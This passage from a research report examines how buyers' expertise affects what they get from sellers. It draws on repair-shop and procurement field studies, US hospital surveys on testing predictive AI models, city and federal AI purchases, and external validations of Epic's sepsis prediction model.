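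Buyers who know a little can fare worse than buyers who know nothing. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, sent identical laptops to 119 German repair shops with the memory modules loosened, a fault that could be fixed by pushing them back into place. They randomly varied the email each shop received beforehand, and the people who delivered the laptops did not know what it said. Some emails only announced the visit. Others included a guess about the fault, which the customer had found online, or set a price above which the shop should ask before going ahead.

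| What the email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| A vague but correct guess: the memory | €45 |
| A limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess: the main board | €85 |
| A limit of €200 | €87 |

A correct guess did not lower the price, and the small increase was not statistically significant. A wrong guess roughly doubled the price. Each group had only about 24 shops, so one bill could noticeably change the average. Without one charge of 450 euros, the average after a wrong guess falls to 67 euros. Extra work is unlikely to explain the higher price, because 26 of the 30 repair shops the researchers later surveyed said that a wrong guess would not, or would hardly, lengthen the job. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a wrong guess gives a dishonest shop more room to overcharge, because the customer already expects a bigger repair.

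This result conflicts with the worked model in the previous section, where more expertise never hurt the buyer. A hospital that names the wrong problem to a vendor may get a larger product than it needs. Its staff would do better to test the vendor's proposal than to suggest a diagnosis they can't support.

Consulting other experts did not reliably help either. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that telling a repair shop about a second opinion neither raised the share of successful repairs nor lowered the price. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which a patient told dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to an online advice service. Unnecessary treatment fell slightly, but the difference was not significant. Customers gained more from choosing the right seller. In a second round of the laptop experiment, shops with better online ratings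 charged less for the same repair, even though the reviews dealt mostly with friendliness and success. But among reviews that Yelp had set aside as less reliable, positive ones were associated with higher prices.

Sellers also respond to whether the customer cares about the bill. The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* reports that repair costs rose by 80% when the shop knew that an insurer would pay. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, use the term "second-degree moral hazard" for sellers supplying or charging more because they expect a customer to be careless about cost. Employees who buy for a hospital or a city also spend someone else's money, so they may get a bad deal because they have little reason to bargain, even if they have the expertise.

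### Officials who buy for governments

The price a government pays for a standard product depends partly on who manages the purchase. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) examined 16 million public purchases in Russia and attributed 39% of the variation in prices for narrowly defined items to the officials and organizations that managed the purchases. Buyers who paid less also did better on measures of spending quality, so their lower prices did not simply reflect worse goods.

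The method estimates how far each buyer's prices depart from what others pay for the same item. Researchers can separate an official's influence from the employer's only if some officials buy for more than one organization. The estimate would be misleading if good officials tended to work where prices were low anyway. It also depends on how the analysis is done, since an early draft put the share at 60%. The method measures how much buyers differ but doesn't show what the better ones know. Some may bargain harder or pay suppliers sooner.

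Other countries show similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) cites an Italian study by Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, which estimated that public buyers would save 21% if they all matched the buyers at the 10th percentile of prices. It also cites Bucciol, Camboni and Valbonesi, who found that buyers' characteristics were a key reason hospitals and other public buyers paid very different prices for the same medical devices.

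A purchasing rule that compensates for missing skill may help weak buyers but add nothing for strong ones. Best and colleagues studied a Russian policy that favored domestic suppliers in bidding and found that the policy substantially improved purchasing performance, but only when ineffective officials carried it out.

Prices are less informative for custom services because no two purchases are alike. Decarolis and colleagues instead measured delays, cost overruns and renegotiations in 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction between 2010 and 2015. Overruns raised the contracts' total cost from $65.2 billion to $109.3 billion. They measured the competence of each of 96 bureaus by averaging its employees' ratings of the overall quality of their unit's work in a government survey.

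A simple comparison of agencies is misleading because competent ones take on harder projects. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose employees rated their agency's work highest, scored 0.75 and 0.60 for cost on a scale where 1 means no overrun. The Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice had the lowest ratings but scored 0.86 and 0.85. The same problem could arise with AI if leading hospitals try the most ambitious systems. Expertise would then look less useful than it is, which would counteract the opposite bias from those hospitals' better data and larger budgets.

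Decarolis and colleagues dealt with this by using employees' deaths as an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes competence but should not otherwise affect the contracts. In one version, they recorded whether a bureau had lost any white-collar employee aged 49 or younger who earned at least $50,000. In the other, they recorded whether the bureau had lost a white-collar employee in the state and year of the contract. They expected well-run bureaus to cope better with such a loss.

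In the version based on local deaths, a death was associated with a fall of 0.14 standard deviations in rated competence and 0.05 in the score for finishing on time. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of a quantity.) Dividing the second fall by the first implies that one standard deviation more competence raises the timeliness score by about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 in the ordinary regression. In the study's main estimates, one standard deviation more competence reduced days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by about half.

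These large estimates depend on deaths affecting contracts only through competence. A death also leaves a vacancy and upsets colleagues, which could delay a project in any office. If so, the estimates exaggerate the effect of competence because they attribute the whole delay to it. Larger bureaus are also more likely to lose someone in a given year. The researchers controlled for each bureau's purchasing budget and experience. They also found no suicides among federal managers in those years, which might have linked the deaths to stress at work. But renegotiation is an imperfect sign of failure, since a good buyer may change a contract after learning something useful.

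The survey question covers a bureau's work in general, so the study does not isolate the ability to judge a supplier. Other evidence in the paper suggests the benefit comes mainly from cooperation among employees, and less from individual skill or incentives. That fits local validation of AI, which draws on several professions. Hiring one specialist may do little if the people who write the contract never consult that specialist.

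More supervision does not always produce better results. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes a study of 262,857 US federal projects. A federal rule requires procurement officers to actively oversee projects above a budget cutoff and waives most checks below it. Projects just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a jump in results there can be attributed to oversight. Oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%, and it was most obstructive for contractors new to public work.

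The comparison would be unreliable if officials or contractors shrank projects to stay under the cutoff, and it is weak evidence about projects far larger or smaller. Still, it separates the effect of requiring checks from the effect of having skilled people do them, because the rule does not make the people who carry out the checks more skilled. Delay and cost are also incomplete measures of the benefit. An inspector who insists on repairing a serious fault makes a project later and more expensive, and a hospital that holds back an AI tool after a failed test would do the same.

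### How far the results reach AI

Sellers in the taxi and laptop experiments could adjust the service to each customer. A vendor that ships the same model to every hospital can adjust only the price, contract terms and support for each one, so the field experiments apply most directly to these.

The outcomes differ too. A false taxi bill or a high price for office supplies costs the buyer money but doesn't change the product. Undersupply in the laboratory and detours in Athens are closer to the behavior of an AI system, because the seller changed what the customer received. A seller who undersupplies saves money by doing less, as in the neglect in the worked model. A detour is closer to deliberate favoring, because the driver does something extra for personal gain.

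Repeat business gives AI vendors a reason to be honest that the Athens drivers lacked. But in the laboratory, reputation alone raised the gains from trade only from 18% to 27%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers could identify cheating in these experiments because they knew the shortest route and the correct repair. With AI, even the vendor may not know which label or threshold would serve a particular hospital best, so poor service is harder to attribute to a motive. A similar difficulty arose in the second-opinion experiment, where the computers' fault was harder to diagnose. Shops repaired only 75% of the computers, and Kerschbamer and colleagues note that incompetence and fraud could no longer be cleanly separated. The federal contracts are closer to AI in complexity, but a system that arrived on time and within budget would count as a success in those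 data even if it predicted the wrong thing.

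## What surveys and interviews show about buyers' ability to test AI

The most direct evidence about buyers of AI comes from surveys and interviews. The American Hospital Association has asked thousands of US hospitals whether they test their predictive models on their own patients, and researchers and auditors have interviewed city and federal officials about the AI they bought. These studies show which buyers can check a purchased system, but they contain much less about how the systems behave.

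### How many hospitals test their models

The association sends its technology survey to hospital chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, complete it. Of nonfederal acute care hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Analysts weight the answers so that the respondents resemble all such hospitals in size, ownership, region and several other traits.

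Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient falling ill or missing an appointment (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of the hospitals that used them, 61% tested the models for accuracy on local data and 44% tested them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one racial group.

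ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, reported in a 2025 brief that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of those, 82% tested for accuracy and 74% for bias. These percentages are much higher than the figures from Nong and colleagues for a year earlier, but they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The figures from Nong and colleagues almost certainly count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, because they are close to ONC's 2023 figures for that group. The table compares the two years on both counts.

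| Share of hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after installation | not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after installation | not asked | 58% |

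The share of hospitals that do any testing barely changed, but those that test began testing more of their models. ONC lists the same wording for the accuracy and bias questions in 2023 and 2024, so wording changes do not explain the improvement. For the question about using models, however, respondents chose model types from a list in 2023 but answered yes or no for each type in 2024. The new format can prompt more yes answers, so it may account for part of the rise in use from 66% to 71% that ONC reports.

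A newer round of the survey ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes. The 77% is not comparable with the 32% reported for 2024, because the earlier question covered only generative AI built into the hospital's record system. Use of built-in generative AI rose from 32% to 61%, which is still a very fast increase. Use of built-in predictive models appeared to fall, from 71% to 57%, but this is more likely due to changes in the questions and in the treatment of "don't know" answers than to hospitals removing their models. The paper covers adoption, sources and uses but not testing, so the 2024 figures on testing describe hospitals before most of them had generative AI.

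### What a reported test leaves out

The survey question is about the share of a hospital's models that "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system." A hospital can truthfully count a test that the vendor ran, a test that its parent company ran at another site, or a test of a version it no longer uses. The question sets no minimum number of cases, so a test on very few patients counts. It also doesn't specify which outcome the hospital should test against, so a test against the vendor's own label counts even if that label is the wrong one.

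Respondents also did not report what their tests found or how they acted on the results. A hospital that found a serious fault and changed its threshold gives the same answer as one that did nothing with its results.

Many respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. ONC's notes suggest that these answers belong to the same total as the other percentages. If so, only about 3% of hospitals said that they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and most of the hospitals that did not report a test were unsure. This matters because the respondent is supposed to be the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, though a clinical department may have run a test without the IT office knowing.

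Nobody checked the answers against test records, and hospitals have a reason to overstate a practice that regulators and experts recommend. Weighting corrects for differences in size and ownership between hospitals that responded and those that did not, but it cannot correct for careful hospitals being more willing to answer questions about how careful they are.

Hospital chains also make these percentages harder to interpret. Among for-profit hospitals, the share that reported testing for accuracy matched the share that reported testing for bias in both 2023 (85%) and 2024 (83%). The share using models they had developed themselves fell from 83% to 43% in a single year. Both patterns could arise if a few large chains each gave one answer for all their hospitals. If so, the survey has fewer independent responses than hospitals. ONC attributes some of the large changes in where hospitals get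 their models to decisions by whole hospital systems.

More hospitals assign responsibility for testing models than test them. In 2024, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating models, and 66% had a committee or task force for the purpose. IT staff were accountable at only 41%. These figures show who is accountable, but not whether anyone on the committee can calculate a model's positive predictive value.

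### Which hospitals test

Testing varies widely by hospital type. The 2024 figures below appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
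| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Nonprofit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Customers of Epic, the largest record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in systems and independent hospitals widened between 2023 and 2024. Testing rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. A system can pay for one data team and share it among its hospitals. But its hospitals can also count tests done elsewhere in the system, so the table probably exaggerates how much more they know than independent hospitals about AI's accuracy on their own patients.

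The high figure for Epic's customers shows that a hospital can rely on one dominant vendor for most of its models and still check them. The figure may be high because these customers are larger and richer, or because Epic's software makes testing easier.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on work by Nong and colleagues, who found that hospitals that built their own models also tested more than hospitals that used models from their record vendor. In-house expertise could explain the difference, since people who can build a model can also test one. The difference could also arise because developers have to test a model in order to build it. The survey question covers built and purchased models together, so a hospital might test everything it builds and nothing it buys. Only tests of purchased models would show whether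 expertise protects a deployer from its vendor.

Hospitals that already have the most help are also more likely to build their own models. Among hospitals using predictive models in 2024, 55% of those in systems had developed some of their own, compared with 23% of independent ones. For generative AI, "self-developed" is an even weaker sign of expertise. Richwine and colleagues think it mostly means adapting a commercial model, for example by writing instructions for it.

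Lack of skill is only one possible reason hospitals don't test AI. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists others that Nong and colleagues suggested, including cost, the lack of a financial incentive, underestimation of the harm a model could do, and a belief that testing isn't required. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of research on AI in hospitals, also points to insufficient skills among clinicians and IT workers. Hospitals with high operating margins tested more, which could reflect either money or skill, since they can afford to hire skilled staff.

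Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were the most likely to test them locally, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing were less likely to do so, perhaps because they saw less risk in those uses. Billing was the fastest-growing use in ONC's figures. Among hospitals with predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. A hospital has less reason to look for a billing model's mistakes because they can harm patients while the hospital still gets paid.

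Hospitals adopted generative AI without waiting until they could test their tools thoroughly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and later monitoring) each hospital applied to most of its predictive models. Of the hospitals using such models in 2024, 47% applied all three and 33% applied none. The study also compared early users of generative AI, meaning hospitals already using it, with hospitals planning to start within a year. Other things equal, hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be early users than those that did just one. Hospitals that used predictive models from their electronic health record vendor were 22 percentage points more likely to be early users than those that used only other sources.

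These results suggest that what a hospital's record vendor offers influences which AI the hospital adopts and how soon. Hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to be early users than those that did one, so the results do not show that careful testing slows adoption. Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals planning to adopt within a year were a mix of inexperienced hospitals and cautious, capable ones.

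### How AI reaches city governments

A city's formal purchasing process gives its staff several chances to ask questions. The city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals, a committee scores them and lawyers negotiate a contract. Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed city employees from December 2023 to June 2024, conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without these steps. They base this on what employees told them, since nobody had counted the purchases.

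City employees can usually buy anything below a set price with a government purchasing card. Cities introduced these limits to focus scrutiny on expensive projects, which they assumed were riskier, but a free chatbot can give residents false information as easily as an expensive one. Cities also get AI tools as donations from vendors, foundations and universities, or when a vendor adds AI features to software they already use. Some adopt a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without adding terms of their own.

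One city's IT director said the department often learned of cheap purchases only after employees had made them. Another city sent every vendor arrangement, including donations, through a central review. A city's own rules are therefore part of the reason it may not know what its employees acquire, and it can change those rules without hiring data scientists.

When an IT review did take place, it typically covered security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. Reviewers did not usually ask how accurate the AI system was or whether it would work on local data, because people who review ordinary software tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of incorrect answers with the vendor.

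Staff who did ask vendors for information often didn't get it. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to answer questions in a bid or to fill in the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet. Employees in several cities could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on the city's data, whether copyrighted material had gone into a model, or how accurate the model was for different demographic groups. Vendors also reported results from tests on private datasets, so staff could not compare products.

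Vendors' answers were not always useful either. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model explains, and then not knowing whether the number was good. The fact sheet and similar tools supply questions, but each city must decide which answers are acceptable. A city with no statistician can copy a better-staffed city's questions and still lack the expertise to judge the answers.

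Expertise also had little effect without the authority to reject a purchase. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and its data director, given the pseudonym Rebecca, turned down a product after the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers who reached the same view could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead with vendors that had failed to meet the city's standards. Measuring only staff skills would not capture this difference in authority.

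Vendors often supplied no performance evaluations after installation. The vendor of one city's gunshot detection system provided neither results nor advice on how to obtain them, so city employees devised their own measures and monitored the system themselves. Staff in a few cities welcomed such work, in one case because it protected against a vendor choosing which results to report. Seven of the 19 people interviewed thought vendors should be responsible for monitoring and audits, which would save the city labor but leave vendors evaluating their own products.

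Some vendors cooperated. A drone company openly described the limits of its autonomous technology, and the city wrote its policy to keep the drones out of settings where they were inaccurate. The city could benefit without testing the drones because the vendor was honest and city staff knew how to use the information.

### Federal agencies

Federal agencies have far larger budgets than cities, but their officials describe similar problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements. It also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) reports that officials at all five agencies said they had limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers.

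GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they do not represent federal purchases as a whole. The agreement among agencies is also a little less striking than it sounds, because GAO picked out problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed with all five that they had them. Officials may readily agree that they need more staff, but they also gave specific examples of what the shortage had prevented them from doing.

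When the Department of Veterans Affairs was buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims, its officials struggled to set effective evaluation factors, the criteria for comparing competing vendors, because they lacked technical expertise. If an agency scores proposals on things that do not affect the quality of decisions, it may reject the best system, and monitoring the winner after the contract is signed will not undo that choice. GAO does not report whether this happened at the department.

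In another case, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much government purchasing, acquired software for tracking the maintenance of facilities and equipment. The product included a customer service chatbot that GSA had not requested. An agency that has not stated requirements for a chatbot has no agreed standard for judging it. GAO warns that accepting AI without terms written for it raises the risk of unexpected costs and unnoticed declines in performance.

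The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from disasters. Officials wanted the vendor to carry out testing after the award to improve the planning features, but they could not require it. Awarding a new contract would have taken too long to meet FEMA's deadlines, so the agency placed an order under an existing one, which limited the terms it could add. More data scientists would not have removed this limit, because it came from the choice of contract. FEMA has since retired the tool.

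FEMA staff did find a weakness in a different system, which assessed disaster damage from aerial images. The model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and staff expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract could not learn of it from the files. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and later retired this system as well. None of the four agencies with acquisitions in the sample required staff to record such lessons, and officials said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

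Experience improved some purchases. Maven searches satellite and aerial imagery for possible military targets. The Defense Department wanted the technology quickly, so it first funded Maven without clear requirements. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They later assembled teams of computer scientists, engineers and testers, tried several vendors on small contracts before committing to larger ones, and began adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. GSA now tests leading chatbot models, partly to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices.

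Even well-staffed agencies lack settled methods for testing AI. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist because the systems are varied and complex. Federal purchasing guidance issued in April 2025 calls for agencies to bring in experts and test AI, but it cannot provide the experts or the tests.

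### Buyers outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries, but it points to obstacles that have little to do with technical skill. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a qualitative study of a European hospital network, found that staff were unsure which kinds of testing and collaboration with companies the rules allowed. Unclear internal procedures and conflicting interpretations of the law made this harder. Respondents also wanted agreements with vendors to specify access to patient data and what each side would contribute, to avoid later disputes.

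The Danish and Swedish sites had set up central innovation groups that handle the administrative and regulatory work for all such projects, including prototype testing. Like the American hospital systems, these groups spread scarce expertise across many users. The contract was the barrier for the Ontario college described earlier. None of these studies covers private companies outside health care, and businesses that can measure a tool's effect on their sales may be better at judging it than hospitals or governments.

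### Unchecked systems and changed systems

The surveys record whether hospitals tested their models, not how well the models performed. They therefore can't rule out that a vendor's model behaves the same for customers who test it and customers who don't, in which case low capacity would leave faults undiscovered without causing them. Nong argues that hospitals with fewer resources buy ready-made products that may suit a different population of patients. Low capacity could plausibly produce worse predictions this way, but the survey did not measure it.

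The interviews give more direct evidence. City employees gave several examples of vendors that disclosed basic information only when asked, which fits the neglect argument. But these examples don't show that the AI itself behaves differently, because a vendor that stays silent about its error rates may be selling the same model to a city that asks about them.

Neither GSA's chatbot nor FEMA's imagery model shows a system favoring its vendor. In GSA's case, the vendor decided part of what the product does, but GAO does not report that the chatbot worked badly or steered users toward the vendor's other products, and an agency with more expertise might have been glad to have it. FEMA's model was known to confuse types of dwellings, but that doesn't obviously benefit the vendor and looks like plain inaccuracy.

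A buyer's capacity to test a system affects whether it keeps that system. Veterans Affairs tried a tool that scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, and retired it before regular use after concluding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. A buyer unable to make that comparison might have kept paying for the tool and relying on it. Maven is closer to a before-and-after comparison, since the same program became a more demanding customer. But GAO describes changes in the contracts, not in the accuracy of the models, and the technology was improving over the same years anyway.

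Low capacity could also change the AI's behavior if hospitals leave unsuitable default settings in place. The survey has no question about thresholds, so it does not show how often this happens.

A better study is feasible because the American Hospital Association sells the survey data. Researchers could match hospitals' answers with the measured performance of one vendor's model at each site. Epic's customers would provide a comparison group, since about a fifth of them did not report testing most of their models for accuracy. The researchers would have to score every hospital against the same definition of the disease and adjust for differences in patients and data quality. If the hospitals that didn't report this testing did worse mainly because of their thresholds or local setup, low capacity would have changed how the system behaved. If they did no worse, the lack of testing would have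 left them unaware of their model's faults without adding to those faults.

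## The Epic sepsis model: vendor claims against hospital tests

Epic's sepsis model is the closest existing case to that comparison. Epic supplied one model to hundreds of US hospitals, and researchers at several of them measured how well it worked on their own patients. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a redesigned one in November 2022, so the two versions also show what the company changed after outsiders tested the first.

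### How version 1 worked

Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight and turns the total into a risk score. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model relies less on chance patterns. Every customer got the same weights. The model gave each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the company had studied hundreds of possible inputs and kept 50, including lab results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital stays. According to Healthcare Innovation, the training data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

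Epic trained the model with a label that marked which patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a physician who helped test the model at Michigan, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis. Epic dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. But hospitals bill differently and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so the cases that were noticed and billed didn't always match the patients who had it.

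Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name this as one possible reason for its poor results in later tests in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can make the model look more accurate without giving the doctor new information. According to Tech Brew (2021), Singh told the health news site STAT that the model was essentially predicting what physicians were already doing.

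Outsiders could not easily check these details because Epic shares its documentation only with customers. Even researchers who tested the model describe the label differently. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) write in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that Epic had classified patients by their lactic acid values.

Epic reported accuracy, measured by AUROC, of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. It gave no single best estimate, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

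### The Michigan study

In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of version 1 on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The researchers replaced Epic's label with a clinical definition, which counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. They also excluded scores that came too late to help.

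The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Flagging the same number of hospitalizations at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model was only modestly better than chance.

Most of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught were already getting treatment, and clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183. An alert could have made the most difference for those 183, who were 7% of all sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

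### Epic's reply

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before using the model on real patients. Epic called a score of 6 a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and said ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

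The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. A hospital could change the threshold, who received the alerts and what they did next, but it could not change how the model ranked patients because the weights were fixed. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fair if staff would have kept responding when seven out of eight alerts were false.

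Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) describes a validation utility that lets each health system measure the model's performance on its own patients. Many vendors don't give customers a way to test their models. But such a tool can reveal a bad label only if the hospital supplies a better one.

The two sides mainly disagreed about when sepsis begins. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Both AUROCs could be accurate, each for its own definition. A later study by Cull and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues summarize, supports this reading. It used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. But a nurse deciding whom to examine needs a model that works before anyone has diagnosed sepsis.

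### Why results varied

Version 1 did worse at some hospitals than at others, so the label was not its only problem. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

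Patel and colleagues obtained the nine results from the study team. At the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. At the two where the rate was below 5%, it was 0.72. The sepsis rate does not fully explain the differences, since one hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60. Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average of 0.65. All eleven results were below Epic's range.

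In these results, more expertise did not get hospitals a better model. Large academic hospitals employ the most data scientists, but they also treat many of the sickest patients, for whom version 1 worked worst. Their expertise did let them discover the problem.

Kamran and colleagues, also at the University of Michigan, tested version 1 on 77,582 encounters. Its AUROC was 0.62, but fell to 0.47 when they counted only the scores from before clinicians started treating sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues report. At 0.47, a patient who developed sepsis was slightly more likely to have a lower score than a patient who did not. Part of the fall may come from the method, because removing the later scores leaves patients with sepsis less time to reach a high one. But a model that reacts to doctors' orders would also be expected to perform worse on the earlier scores.

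Epic told TechTarget that the model had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did. Ostermayer and colleagues measured the timing of its alerts in two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023, using Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The model flagged 2,253 of 5,433 patients with sepsis. Half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

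The Houston paper also reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but this figure is doubtful. It is based on 550 patients whose alert came in the six hours before sepsis, but the paper's timing analysis gives 1,126. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

A model that isn't updated can also fit its patients less well over time. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts increased during the first wave of the pandemic even though hospitals had fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan Medicine called the number of alerts untenable.

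### Evidence that version 1 helped

A model with a poor AUROC can still help patients if staff respond well to its alerts. The best evidence comes from MetroHealth, a public safety-net health system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care with or without staff seeing the model's warnings. According to Barey, patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner and had shorter stays when staff saw the warnings. But pharmacists and physicians responded to the warnings as a team, so the trial tested the model and the teamwork together. MetroHealth also validated the model before using it, which a hospital with few specialists might not have done.

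The evidence on deaths is weaker. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health after it adopted the model (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*). Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying of sepsis in the hospital fell by 44% after the alert went live. Dutta and colleagues warn that such before-and-after comparisons are prone to bias. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, and its sepsis death rate will fall even if no additional patient survives.

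The natural comparison for the model is the simpler checklists that hospitals would otherwise have used. Barey said that the model found about 10% more patients with sepsis than one common checklist while flagging 27% fewer patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 Epic updates in 30 days*, a 2023 study found that the model was more accurate than the existing tools at high thresholds, but it missed a larger share of true cases and warned staff later. Epic replied that the study did not reflect its updated model.

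### Payments for adopting Epic's tools

In July 2021, STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The payments came from the Honor Roll, a program Epic launched in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review summarized the investigation and obtained a reply from Epic.

Epic did not deny the payments, and it confirmed that hospitals in the program had to use an early prediction model for sepsis. But it said that the program was voluntary, that its own model was free, and that hospitals could use another vendor's model or build their own. STAT's account is less complete if readers take it to mean that Epic paid hospitals specifically to use Epic's model. In practice the difference may have been small, because a free model already inside the record system is much easier to adopt than a rival's. A hospital with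 few technical staff would have found it especially hard to use any other model.

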